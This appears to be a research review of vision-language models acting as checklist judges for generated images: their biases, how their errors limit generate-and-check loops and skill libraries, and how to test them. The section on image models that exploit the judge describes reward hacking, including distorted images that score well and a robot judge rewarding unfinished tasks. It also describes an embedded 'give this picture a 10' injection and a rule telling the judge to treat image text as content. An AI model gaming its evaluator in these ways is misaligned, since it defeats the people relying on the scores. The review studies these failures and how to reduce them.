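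The second answer therefore determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. The table gives averages over all six models and five datasets, calculated from each model's published results. In the middle row, the judge describes the relevant evidence before it sees the proposed answer.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
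| Evidence first, then the answer | 59.4% | 26.0% | 57.3% |
| Contrast, Measure and Bind | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

The paper's main table gives slightly better averages for MirageCheck, with 39.5% of wrong answers accepted and a balanced accuracy of 61.2%. Either way, much of the drop in false acceptance comes with more rejections of right answers. But extra strictness doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while rejecting the same number of answers at random lowered it to 55.3%. In another test, it was more accurate than a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts. MirageCheck needs about nine calls per question, so using it on every item of a ten-item checklist would take about 90 calls.

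In the five-round loop, the judge accepted 87.7% of initially wrong answers at least once while they were wrong. MirageCheck reduced that share to 42.7%. It also stopped the loop from doing harm, but five rounds of correction barely raised accuracy, from 41.2% to 41.3%. With MedGemma, false acceptance rose on three of the five datasets.

The 71.0% figure should not be applied to image checklists. All six models are small, and in a side comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The larger judges in KnowVis passed a much smaller share of unmet items. The task also differs, because a medical model checking its own wrong answer looks again at the image it misread, whereas a model checking its own drawing is looking at it for the first time.

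### Captions and panels of judges

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, studied a larger set of judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twelve vision-language models each wrote one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

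A model that scores its own captions highly may just write good captions. To separate quality from bias, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a grid, with a column for each judge and a row for each caption writer. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread, which removes differences in how generous the judges are. They then did the same to every row, which removes differences in how good the writers are. Each resulting number shows whether a judge rates a writer higher or lower than the other judges do.

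All twelve models rated their own captions above the panel's average, both with and without reference captions. If there were no bias and the results were independent, the chance of all twelve doing so would be about 1 in 4,000. Without references, the self-preference scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84.

These numbers are standard deviations, so they measure how unusual a judge's score for itself is compared with the other judges' scores, not how many marks it adds. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which a judge would reach by giving itself even one mark more than the other eleven if those eleven all gave the same score. The study also has no correct verdicts for these captions, so it can't distinguish self-preference from own-error dependence. In one example that looks like own-error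 dependence, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper who was not in the photograph, while most other judges marked it down.

Some models favoured others from the same family. Four models based on Qwen gave each other twelve scores, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which inherit parts of its training. Replacing the judge in a loop with another model from the same family may therefore not remove the bias.

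Koyama and colleagues removed most of the favouritism by using a panel of judges. They combined the scores of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, with weights learned from human ratings. The panel's self-preference score, measured against its own members, was 0.15. Its agreement with people was about the same as GPT-4o's on one set of human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.564, against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590, against 0.615).

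Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of five text judges reduced the bias without removing it. Including good judges in the panel mattered most, and the variety of model families mattered less. A panel can still share a mistake, as judges from different families did in Bhatnagar's experiment.

### Training an image model on its relative's critiques

A biased judge can still be useful. Wu and colleagues trained the image model Qwen-Image-2512 on critiques of its own pictures. For each prompt, the model draws a draft and a critic looks for faults. If the critic finds one, it rewrites the prompt to stress the correction, for example that there should be exactly two cups. A copy of the image model then receives the rewritten prompt. The original model, which sees only the user's prompt, is trained to make the same choices as the copy while drawing.

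The critic and the image model are separate but related models, although the paper presents the method as self-improvement. The critic is a fixed Qwen-VL model, and Qwen-Image uses a model from the same family to process prompts. Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger critic from another company. In the third row, the image model also generates a new image from the rewritten prompt, and the example counts only if the Qwen critic accepts that image.

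| Critic used in training | GenEval (0 to 1) | GenEval 2, geometric mean (0 to 100) | Text in images (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 32.6 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.808 | 32.4 | 0.761 |
| Qwen-VL, with a second check | 0.818 | 35.1 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.882 | 35.5 | 0.775 |

The Qwen critic was good enough to produce a clear gain on the easier GenEval, but not on GenEval 2 without the second check. The differences of two or three points on GenEval 2 are modest, since the untrained model's score there varied by about one point between runs. Still, the second check seems to have helped, even though it came from the same critic. If the critic had simply repeated its errors, as the medical judges did, another verdict from it should have added little.

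Luna did best on both tests of prompt-following, and its advantage on GenEval was largest for object positions. Gemini's average rating for position was 6.85 out of 10 without training, 8.79 after training with the Qwen critic and 9.88 after training with Luna. This fits the earlier finding that weaker judges struggle with relations. But Luna is both stronger than the Qwen critic and unrelated to the image model, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. The results support choosing a better critic, but they don't support choosing an unrelated one for its own sake.

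Despite the gains, scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the untrained model already handled well. Training used only drafts that the critic had faulted, so it did not reinforce what the model already did well.

Critiques also helped a model that hadn't been trained on them. One round of criticism and redrawing raised its GenEval 2 score from 31.9 to 42.5, a bigger gain than training on critiques gave. This is good evidence for letting related models check each other's work, though it doesn't show how many faults the critic missed.

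### Tests on generated images

The most direct test of favouritism is in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026). Image models from four developers added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 street photographs taken on clear days. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each edited image looked realistic and kept the rest of the scene unchanged.

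| Edits made by | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepted by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.0% | 99.7% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini | 74.4% | 98.1% | 23.7 points |
| OpenAI | 62.5% | 97.5% | 35.0 points |
| Flux | 38.1% | 74.8% | 36.7 points |

The results show neither favouritism nor self-criticism. Gemini accepted fewer of its own images than the other judges did, which the paper suggests is a sign that it is critical of them. But Gemini was stricter than the other judges about all four developers' edits, and the difference was second smallest for its own company's.

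The figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. In one table, it accepts about 86% of OpenAI's edits. In another, it and Claude accept 97.5% on average, which would require Claude to accept more than 100%. The study has no human verdicts, so it can compare how strict the judges are but can't show whether Gemini misses faults in its own images that it would catch in other models' images.

Vo and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their altered pictures of animals and logos, some made by GPT-4o and some by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither family's models did substantially better on pictures made by their own family. GPT-4.1 still gave the usual count for 89% of the altered logos made by GPT-4o. Judges from different families failed in the same way, so using a judge from another family would not have helped with this kind of fault.

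There are signs that models strongly favour their own work when they grade illustrated explanations, which combine text and pictures. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), GPT-5 gave its own explanations an average of 81.8%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro gave the same explanations 61.2%. Gemini scored its own explanations 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. General leniency can't explain both gaps, because each judge gave the higher score only to its own work. But the comparison covers just 20 problems and two judges, and it can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the writing.

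The closest case to a model grading its own images is a pilot study by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGRPO*. They asked BAGEL, a unified model, whether its images matched the prompts, and it often overlooked obvious errors. In their printed example, the shadow of a hand holding scissors is wrong, but BAGEL answered that the image fulfilled the request. When they told it the image contained mistakes and asked it to find them, it identified the shadow.

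Huang and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that asking the model to find errors activates an ability it already has. The example shows that BAGEL could name the fault, but Huang and colleagues report no results for correct images, where a model told to find mistakes might invent one. They also did not have BAGEL judge other models' images, so it may be just as lenient towards those.

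### What applies to each kind of "own" judge

The table sets out what the evidence suggests for each arrangement.

| The judge | What probably carries over | What nobody seems to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| directed the work but did not draw the image, as in ComfyClaw and GEMS | Own-error dependence for misreadings of the prompt, because the same model writes the instructions and the checklist | Whether it passes its own misreadings more often than another judge would |
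| drew the image, as in a unified model | Repeated errors on details that it cannot make out or misunderstands | Whether it passes its own drawing errors more often than equally bad errors by other models |
| belongs to the same family as the image model, as with Qwen-VL and Qwen-Image | Some shared blind spots, many of which other families have too | Whether it misses more faults in its family's images, as judged by people |

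Self-preference is the least likely of the three biases to carry over. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a judge favours its own captions because the same weights produced them, so it finds their wording probable. ComfyClaw's judge did not produce the pixels it grades, so this explanation doesn't apply. It could apply to a judge assessing a prompt it wrote, but ComfyClaw's judge doesn't see the agent's expanded prompt.

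## What do grading errors do inside the loop?

A judge's errors limit how good a loop's accepted images can be. A better judge raises that limit, as does feedback that makes the next image more likely to be right, but extra attempts alone do not. In the best controlled test so far, repairing named faults gained nearly eight times as much as generating a second image from the same prompt.

### The limit that the judge sets

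Suppose that every attempt is a fresh image and is good, meaning that it meets every requirement, with probability p. The judge accepts good images at rate t and bad ones at rate f. On any attempt, the loop accepts a good image with probability pt and a bad one with probability (1 − p)f. If it accepts neither, it draws again and faces the same odds. The first accepted image is therefore good with probability

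pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts affects only how often the loop accepts anything, and does not appear in this formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version and tests it on language models' answers to maths, science and programming tasks.

The table uses t = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

| Chance that one attempt is good | Five attempts include a good image | Twenty attempts include a good image | Loop accepts a good image within five attempts | Loop accepts a good image within twenty attempts |
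|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 100% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 100% | 65% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 88% | 22% | 25% |

In the last row, twenty attempts nearly always include a good image, but the loop returns one only a quarter of the time because it usually stops at a bad one first.

The formula is easier to apply as odds. Accepting an image multiplies the odds that it is good by t ÷ f, which is 3 here. At p = 0.4, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1. For the eight-item strict pass in the section on whole checklists, the multiplier was about 3.2 for images with a single fault. With that multiplier, if an image model gets 31% of prompts fully right, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did on GenEval 2, about 59% of its accepted images would be fully right. The real figure could be higher, because images with several faults are usually easier to reject.

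Making the judge stricter therefore helps only if f falls by a larger factor than t. The same is true of taking a majority vote among more judges. On maths problems, Iyengar found that going from one verdict to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The multiplier fell slightly, so the extra verdicts didn't help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models, so the majority vote mostly repeated the mistake. On science questions, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

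Prompts also differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose that p is 0.7 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the rest. Then 67% of the images that the judge accepts on the first attempt are good, but only 34% of those it accepts on the fourth are, because most of the easy prompts have already left the loop. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern for maths problems, where accepted answers were wrong more often when they had taken more attempts.

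Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, calculated the best number of attempts at writing a program when a limited set of tests lets some wrong programs pass. They assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number was often five or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, because an accepted program was too likely to be wrong and the penalty was too high. The same could be true of images. At p = 0.1 in the table, three out of four accepted images are bad, so a user who minds a bad image as much as they value a good one would do better with no image.

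### What targeted repair changes

A repair uses the judge's feedback on the previous attempt, so the attempts aren't independent. If the judge correctly reports that one pig is missing, the agent can act on that, which raises the next attempt's probability of success, p.

Suppose that p, the chance that an image is good, is 0.1 for the first image and that repair raises it to 0.4 for the second. An accepted second image is good 67% of the time, compared with 25% without repair. But the judge accepts a bad first image for 27% of prompts, and those images are never repaired. Across both rounds, 45% of accepted images are good, which is much better than resampling but well short of 67%.

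Repair probably changes f as well. The agent fixes the faults the judge flags, so more of the remaining faults are ones it can't detect. Bhatnagar's judge likewise missed more faults in images that another vision-language model had already picked. In a related result, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose with the ability of the model that wrote them, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. An error rate measured on first drafts may therefore be too low for repaired images.

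False failures add a different risk, since a repair can damage an image that was already right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a simple condition for when checking and repairing helps:

(share bad) × (share of those caught) × (share of those fixed) > (share good) × (share of those wrongly rejected) × (share of those broken)

If the judge catches 70% of bad images and repair fixes half of those, the loop fixes 35% of the bad images. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good images and repair ruins half of those, the loop ruins 5% of the good ones. At these rates, repair helps as long as fewer than 87.5% of images are already good. With a strong image model and easy prompts, the share of good images would be higher than that, and the loop would do harm unless it kept the earlier image and chose correctly between the two.

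Dastidar measured these quantities in Leni, an office-work agent, in a study by the company that sells it. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the whole system scored 11 points above its underlying model. Checking contributed 1.5 of those points, or six tasks, and tools and prompting contributed the rest. The check caught only about 20% of errors, but the agent fixed about 75% of those, and false alarms caused no observed damage. When the model that wrote the spreadsheet also checked it, the check rescued two tasks instead of six. These counts are tiny, but the breakdown suggests that most of a loop's gain can come from parts other than its judge.

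### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

ComfyClaw returns the attempt with the highest score, and many other loops do the same when no image passes. The winning score tends to be too high, because the winner is usually both better than the other attempts and luckier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average size of this error for the best-scoring of several candidates:

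overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. κ is the average maximum when one value per candidate is drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five candidates. The formula leaves out any error that affects every candidate equally.

Picking the top-scoring attempt works well for avoiding bad failures but poorly for choosing among images that all look fine. Suppose, using the earlier figures for an overall score, that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the true quality of five late attempts has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The top-scoring attempt should, on average, score 1.3 points above the mean of the five but be only 0.26 points better in true quality. If true quality instead has a standard deviation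 of 2.5 points, as it might when some attempts fail badly, the top-scoring attempt should score 3.1 points above the mean and be 2.7 points better.

The highest-scoring image is still the best guess at which image is best, but its score is not a reliable measure of quality. ComfyClaw's rise from 0.31 to 0.96 on the clock and pigs example doesn't reliably show how much the image improved, because 0.96 is the highest of several scores from the same judge that guided the repairs.

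Ties cause a further loss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. ComfyClaw's judge gives whole-number scores, so two attempts that pass every item and score 8 are tied even if one is better.

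Picking the highest-scoring answer works better than accept-or-reject judging on some tasks and worse on others. Iyengar found that picking the answer scored highest by a combined set of text judges succeeded on 86% to 93% of maths problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On science questions it succeeded on about 43%, below the 46% to 49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict.

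### Repair and resampling with the same number of images

*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) includes the comparison that most papers on generation loops leave out. Its system never changes the image model. A language model turns the user's request into a list of requirements, gathers facts and reference images if needed, adds stored advice from earlier requests and rewrites the prompt. After each image, a judge gives scores from 1 to 5 for following instructions, factual faithfulness, visible defects, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The system accepts the image if the weighted average is at least 4.5 and the scores for instructions and defects are both above 3.

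In this standard form, the external evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses a checklist, but the judge inside the loop doesn't. The evaluator counts an image as correct only if the image passes every item. Han and colleagues wrote checklists averaging 8.5 items for 961 difficult requests and kept 431 of those requests for testing.

In the comparison, every method started from the same first image, generated by Wan2.7-Image. If the judge accepted that image, the system delivered it. Otherwise, each method generated exactly one more image.

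| After a rejection | Strict passes | Gain over the first image |
|---|---|---|
| No second image | 53.4% | |
| Same prompt again, with the judge choosing between the two images | 55.0% | 1.6 points |
| New prompt, written knowing only that the image failed | 56.6% | 3.2 points |
| New prompt, written for the named faults, without fixed requirements | 57.8% | 4.4 points |
| New prompt, written for the named faults, with fixed requirements | 65.7% | 12.3 points |

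"Fixed requirements" means that the system keeps the original list unchanged during repair, so the new prompt has to preserve what was already correct in the image. Removing this constraint lowered the score by 7.9 points, or 34 requests. Feedback that only named the faults scored just 1.2 points higher than generic feedback. The rewriter seems to need information about both what to change and what to keep.

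One request asked for a desert petrol station with a complete Shell emblem in two places. The first image had the scallop shell but not the word "Shell", and the judge flagged the omission. The repair instructions named the missing word and listed "graphic only, no text" among the things to avoid, and the second image passed all nine checklist items. Neither resampling nor generic feedback fixed the omission.

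The judge's false-accept rate on delivered images was 24.8%, measured against the external evaluator. If the same rate applied to first images, the system would have delivered about 50 of the 201 faulty ones without trying to repair them. Better fault detection could have produced a larger gain, although repair might have failed on some of those 50.

Much of the system's total improvement came before any grading. A single image generated from the user's own request passed 38.3% of the time, and rewriting the prompt, retrieving facts and using stored advice raised the first image's pass rate by 15.1 points.

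To produce the stored advice, a language model read the external evaluator's item-by-item verdicts on 530 requests, then wrote short tips and noted which kinds of checklist item tended to fail. These requests were separate from the test requests, so the system never saw the test answers. But it did learn from the same evaluator that later graded it, on checklists from the same benchmark. Some of the advice could reflect what Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to pass, and there were no human labels to check this.

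The two-image system scored 55.7% without the advice library, 56.8% with 131 pieces of advice, 61.3% with 266, and 65.7% with all 527. The repair comparison used the full library, which feeds advice into both the first prompt and the repair, so we don't know whether repair would still gain 12.3 points without the library.

### Changing only the judge

Han and colleagues also swapped the judge and kept the rest of the system fixed. They used MindBench, a set of 500 requests that need knowledge or reasoning, with Qwen-Image-2.0 as the image model and up to two repairs. The error column shows how far each judge's scores on the five-point scale were, on average, from a teacher model's scores for 90 images.

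| Judge inside the loop | Average error | Strict passes |
|---|---|---|
| No loop, one image from the original request | | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Not reported | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.598 | 38.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 30% of the examples | 0.596 | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on 60% | 0.582 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Not reported | 43.4% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Not reported | 44.2% |
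| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on all the examples | 0.453 | 44.8% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.403 | 48.2% |

Changing only the judge changed the result by 24 points. With Qwen3.6-Plus as judge, the whole system did barely better than a single unassisted image. That judge may have accepted nearly everything, or its grading errors may have led to the wrong repairs. We can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

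The best judge was a 27-billion-parameter model trained on images from the system's own runs. A teacher model supplied the target scores and reasons, so the judge did not learn from its own verdicts. The reinforcement learning stage penalized the worst mistakes, such as accepting an image that clearly broke the request, so heavily that good scores elsewhere could not offset them. This is sensible for a loop because a false pass ends the search.

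The trained judge's lead over GPT-6-Astra is only 4 points, or 20 requests, so chance could account for much of it. The comparison also favours the trained judge, because about 1,500 of its roughly 2,000 training requests followed the task categories of MindBench and a similar benchmark. The evidence that training improved the model is stronger. The same model rose from 38.6% to 48.2% after training, and most of the improvement came when its scoring error fell. Han and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new judge collects data for the next, but they have tested only one pass through it.

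### ComfyClaw's gains under another judge

Li and colleagues scored ComfyClaw with an external evaluator, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, instead of using the scores from the system's own judge. Their baseline runs the workflow once, with the starting tools and skills but no feedback. The scores below are averages across four benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent, which is also the judge | Image model | One pass | ComfyClaw | Gain on GenEval 2 alone |
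|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LongCat-Image | 67.1 | 75.5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Z-Image-Turbo | 67.9 | 77.8 | 20.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | LongCat-Image | 65.1 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | Z-Image-Turbo | 63.8 | 78.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | LongCat-Image | 39.1 | 43.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Z-Image-Turbo | 58.9 | 65.0 | 3.5 |

These are large gains, and human raters who didn't know which method had produced each image agreed that the images improved. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, their average rating rose from 3.65 to 4.49 out of 5 for LongCat-Image and from 4.26 to 4.53 for Z-Image-Turbo.

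But the evaluator's scores and the human ratings showed the larger improvement on different benchmarks. For LongCat-Image on GenEval 2, the evaluator's score rose by 23.5 points and the human rating by only 0.39. On DPG-Bench, the evaluator's score rose by 1.6 points and the human rating by 0.93. The human scale includes aesthetics and technical quality, so the agent's richer prompts may have raised the ratings even where the images followed the request no better.

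The evaluator's errors could make the measured gain too small or too large. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was close to chance on attributes and relations in T2I-CoReBench, and a weak judge with constant error rates makes real gains look smaller. But ComfyClaw's images have already passed through a vision-language judge, so their remaining faults may be harder for another such model to detect, which would make the gain look larger.

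The comparison with a single pass also combines several changes. ComfyClaw generates more images, keeps the one with the highest score, bases its repairs on named faults and uses a growing skill library. Li and colleagues say that it scored 4 points higher than a version with the verifier but no evolving skills, but their results tables don't include that version. They also report no condition that generates the same number of images without feedback. Based on the ImageRSI results, extra images alone would probably explain only a small part of the gain, but this is a guess because ImageRSI is a different system. Gemma's smaller gains don't isolate the judge's effect either, because Gemma was worse at building workflows and presumably also at grading.

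### When more retries make things worse

*IMUG-Bench* found a much less encouraging result when BAGEL judged its own images. The benchmark used Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking as its evaluator and averaged the scores over image requests in multi-turn conversations.

| Method | Average image score |
|---|---|
| One image | 54.1 |
| Self-checking, up to one retry | 55.2 |
| Self-checking, up to two retries | 54.6 |
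| Self-checking, up to three retries | 53.7 |
| Best of four images, chosen by BAGEL | 58.2 |
| Best of five images, chosen by BAGEL | 58.6 |
| Written plan before drawing, no grading | 65.9 |

Self-checking raised the score by about a point with one retry, but by the third retry the score was slightly lower than without self-checking. On the benchmark's mixed category, the score fell from 52.8 to 48.2 after two retries. One likely reason is that the procedure keeps the latest image when none passes, so a bad repair replaces a better earlier image. BAGEL also has to generate, check and repair the images itself. If it misidentifies the fault or can't make the repair it proposes, each retry is another chance to damage the image.

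Choosing among several images worked better than repairing them, the opposite of what happened in ImageRSI. Choosing among four images scored 4.5 points higher than self-checking with three retries, which also allows up to four images but stops early if BAGEL accepts one. BAGEL seems good enough to compare its images but too weak to diagnose their faults. The medical judges in the previous section had a similar weakness, because most of their wrong answers were still wrong after five rounds of correction.

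Some loops combine independent draws with successive repairs. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of images between the two. With four or more images, successive repairs beat independent draws. With sixteen, the best split was two independent starts with eight steps each. If the first start goes wrong early, repair alone may never fix it, but the loop can still use the second.

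Planning gained BAGEL 11.8 points, more than any form of grading did. In ImageRSI, too, a large part of the improvement came before the judge gave its first verdict. When the judge is weak, better instructions for the first image may help more than any number of retries.

### How a wrong verdict becomes advice

In a loop without memory, a false pass affects only one image. In ComfyClaw, it can also affect later images, because the system sorts its runs into successes and failures by its own judge's score, groups similar runs and writes skills from the patterns. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, ComfyClaw produced 318 skills in 4,768 versions, and these skills accounted for about half of the agent's skill consultations.

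The limit derived above also applies to the success group. With the error rates used there, three quarters of the "successes" would be faulty on a kind of prompt where p is 0.1. Those are also the prompts for which the agent most needs advice.

To test a new or changed skill, ComfyClaw's agent writes three new prompts, runs them with and without the change, and keeps the change if the average judge score doesn't fall. A skill with no effect would pass at least half the time. A skill that truly lowers the score by one standard deviation of the test's noise would pass about 16% of the time. When it does pass, its measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, by the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, so it looks like an improvement.

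More prompts would reduce the noise but would not correct errors the judge makes consistently, because the same judge labels the original runs and grades the test. One of the skills the agent consulted most on GenEval 2, "exact-seven-count", was read 395 times. Its value depends on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell seven objects from six or eight in a generated image, which Li and colleagues did not test. If it can't, the skill may teach the agent to produce images in which Claude miscounts the objects as seven.

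ImageRSI's test appears stricter. It compares images made with and without a piece of advice from the same random seed, hides which is which from the evaluator, and rejects the advice if the image is worse in any trial. But the system wrote one candidate piece of advice for each of 530 requests and kept 527, so either nearly all the advice was good or the test rarely detected bad advice.

*NOVA* (2026) shows mathematically how errors can accumulate in any system that keeps what its verifier accepts and learns from it. Genuine new discoveries become rarer over time. If the rate of false acceptance stays the same, invalid items can eventually enter the archive faster than valid ones, and the system then generates more items like the invalid ones. To avoid this, the verifier has to improve as the easy discoveries run out. A skill library for images is this kind of system, though nobody seems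 to have measured how many of its entries are wrong.

Training on accepted outputs has the same problem. Stroebl and colleagues point out that when a verifier selects training examples, its false passes enter the data as correct examples. Removing the resulting errors from a trained model's parameters is much harder than deleting a bad skill from a library.

### Image models that exploit the judge

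Grading errors matter most when the judge's score is the reward, the number an image model is trained to increase. If a certain kind of fault raises the score, or doesn't lower it, training will favour images with that fault whenever they score well otherwise. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to plan anything.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small unified model, against four rewards: HPS, a model of human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; those two together; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. ORM is the closest of the four to the judges covered in this report.

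Each run raised the reward it was trained on but mostly failed to improve other measures. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the centre, while scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. All four rewards led to distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

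A test on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one distorted image, suggests why. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 39 and scored the distorted one higher in 14. A generator trained on ORM gains little by drawing a proper tennis racket, because a distorted one usually gets the same score.

Training against a flawed judge still improved average realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that need world knowledge. The untrained model scored 0.355 for realism, and the model trained on ORM scored 0.475. Adding a reward that penalised distortions raised the score to 0.560. Training against a flawed judge could still leave faults that the judge did not penalise.

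Other work from 2026 fits this account, although the set-ups differ:

- *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) used a reward built from an image generator's internal representations, not from a vision-language model. The reward and a separate preference score rose together at first. In long training, the separate score stalled or fell. The image model had begun to add people whom nobody had requested and to drift towards an anime style.
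- *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model to decide whether a simulated robot had finished a task. The judge often said yes too early. Its reward rose throughout training on one assembly task, and the robot never once completed it.
- *ImagenWorld* (2026) involved grading only. Its judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on whether an image suited the prompt, but was too lenient on unreadable text, glitches at boundaries and misaligned layouts. Training against such a judge would put little pressure on exactly those faults.

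The robot study is the clearest demonstration with an ordinary vision-language judge, because the simulator's state shows whether the task is finished. For images, there is strong evidence that visual rewards in general are prone to exploitation, but the evidence is weaker when the reward comes from an unmodified vision-language model answering a checklist.

Developers still train this way. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026) describes a system trained with a fixed vision-language judge that scores each image from 0 to 10. The judge is told to treat any text in an image as content, never as instructions. This guards against one obvious exploit, an image with "give this picture a 10" written on it. It doesn't protect against faults the judge overlooks, which the image generator can exploit for as long as the judge stays the same.

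One proposed remedy is to change the reward during training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward adversarially so that it can adapt to the image model. When the target was a preference score, evaluators rated its images higher in quality than the standard method's in 70% of comparisons. Training for the preference score still tended to reduce image quality, and training for readable text slightly hurt aesthetics.

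A loop that draws five images optimises against the judge far less than thousands of training steps do, so these failures should be milder in the loop. A skill library lies somewhere in between, because each run makes only a few choices, but the advice builds up over thousands of runs and all of it favours whatever the judge rewards.

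## How can a checklist judge be tested and improved?

A judge's error rates depend on the images, the kinds of requirement and the instructions, so developers need to measure those rates on images from the generation loop where they will use the judge. Of the usual improvements, training a judge for the task has the best evidence. Many systems also use text recognition, object detectors or an "uncertain" verdict, but few researchers have tested each of these separately.

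### A test in six steps

1. Sample images from every stage of the loop, including first drafts, repaired images, rejected images and the ones users received.
2. Have at least two people label each checklist item as met, unmet or unclear without seeing the judge's verdict. Another person settles disagreements.
3. Run the judge on the same images several times, with the settings it has in the loop.
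4. For each kind of requirement, report false passes as a share of unmet items and false failures as a share of met items.
5. Plant faults wherever the sample has too few unmet items.
6. Repeat the test when the image model, the judge or its instructions change.

The sample has to include rejected images. In a loop that requires a strict pass, the judge has answered "yes" to every item on an accepted image, so only rejected images can contain false failures.

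If the labelled sample has a different proportion of "yes" and "no" verdicts from the whole loop, the results need weighting. Suppose the judge answers "yes" 800 times and "no" 200 times, and people label 100 verdicts of each kind, finding 10 of the "yes" verdicts and 40 of the "no" verdicts wrong. In this sample, the judge passed 10 of 70 unmet items, or 14%. But each labelled "yes" represents eight verdicts and each labelled "no" represents two. Across the whole loop, the judge therefore passed about 80 of 200 unmet items, or 40%.

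Xu and colleagues' audit of OmniHarness is a good example of how to do the labelling. Two reviewers independently compared each result with the task's requirements, and a third settled disagreements. None of them saw the verifier's decisions or knew which stored workflows the researchers had corrupted. The audit's accuracy figure is plain agreement, so it is less useful than the procedure. In the main test, the benchmark's own evaluator counted 92.5% of tasks as solved, and at that success rate a verifier that accepted every final result would also look accurate.

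Raters should also judge requirements separately from appearance. For *WeGenBench*, people compared 2,000 image pairs once for how well they matched the prompt and once for how they looked, so that one judgment would not influence the other.

### How many unmet items are enough?

If a judge passes 15 of 50 unmet items, its measured false-pass rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. That is too wide to distinguish a fairly good judge from a poor one. The table shows how the interval narrows with more unmet items. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's method, which is suitable for small samples.

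| Unmet items | False passes | 95% interval for the false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
| 500 | 150 | 26% to 34% |

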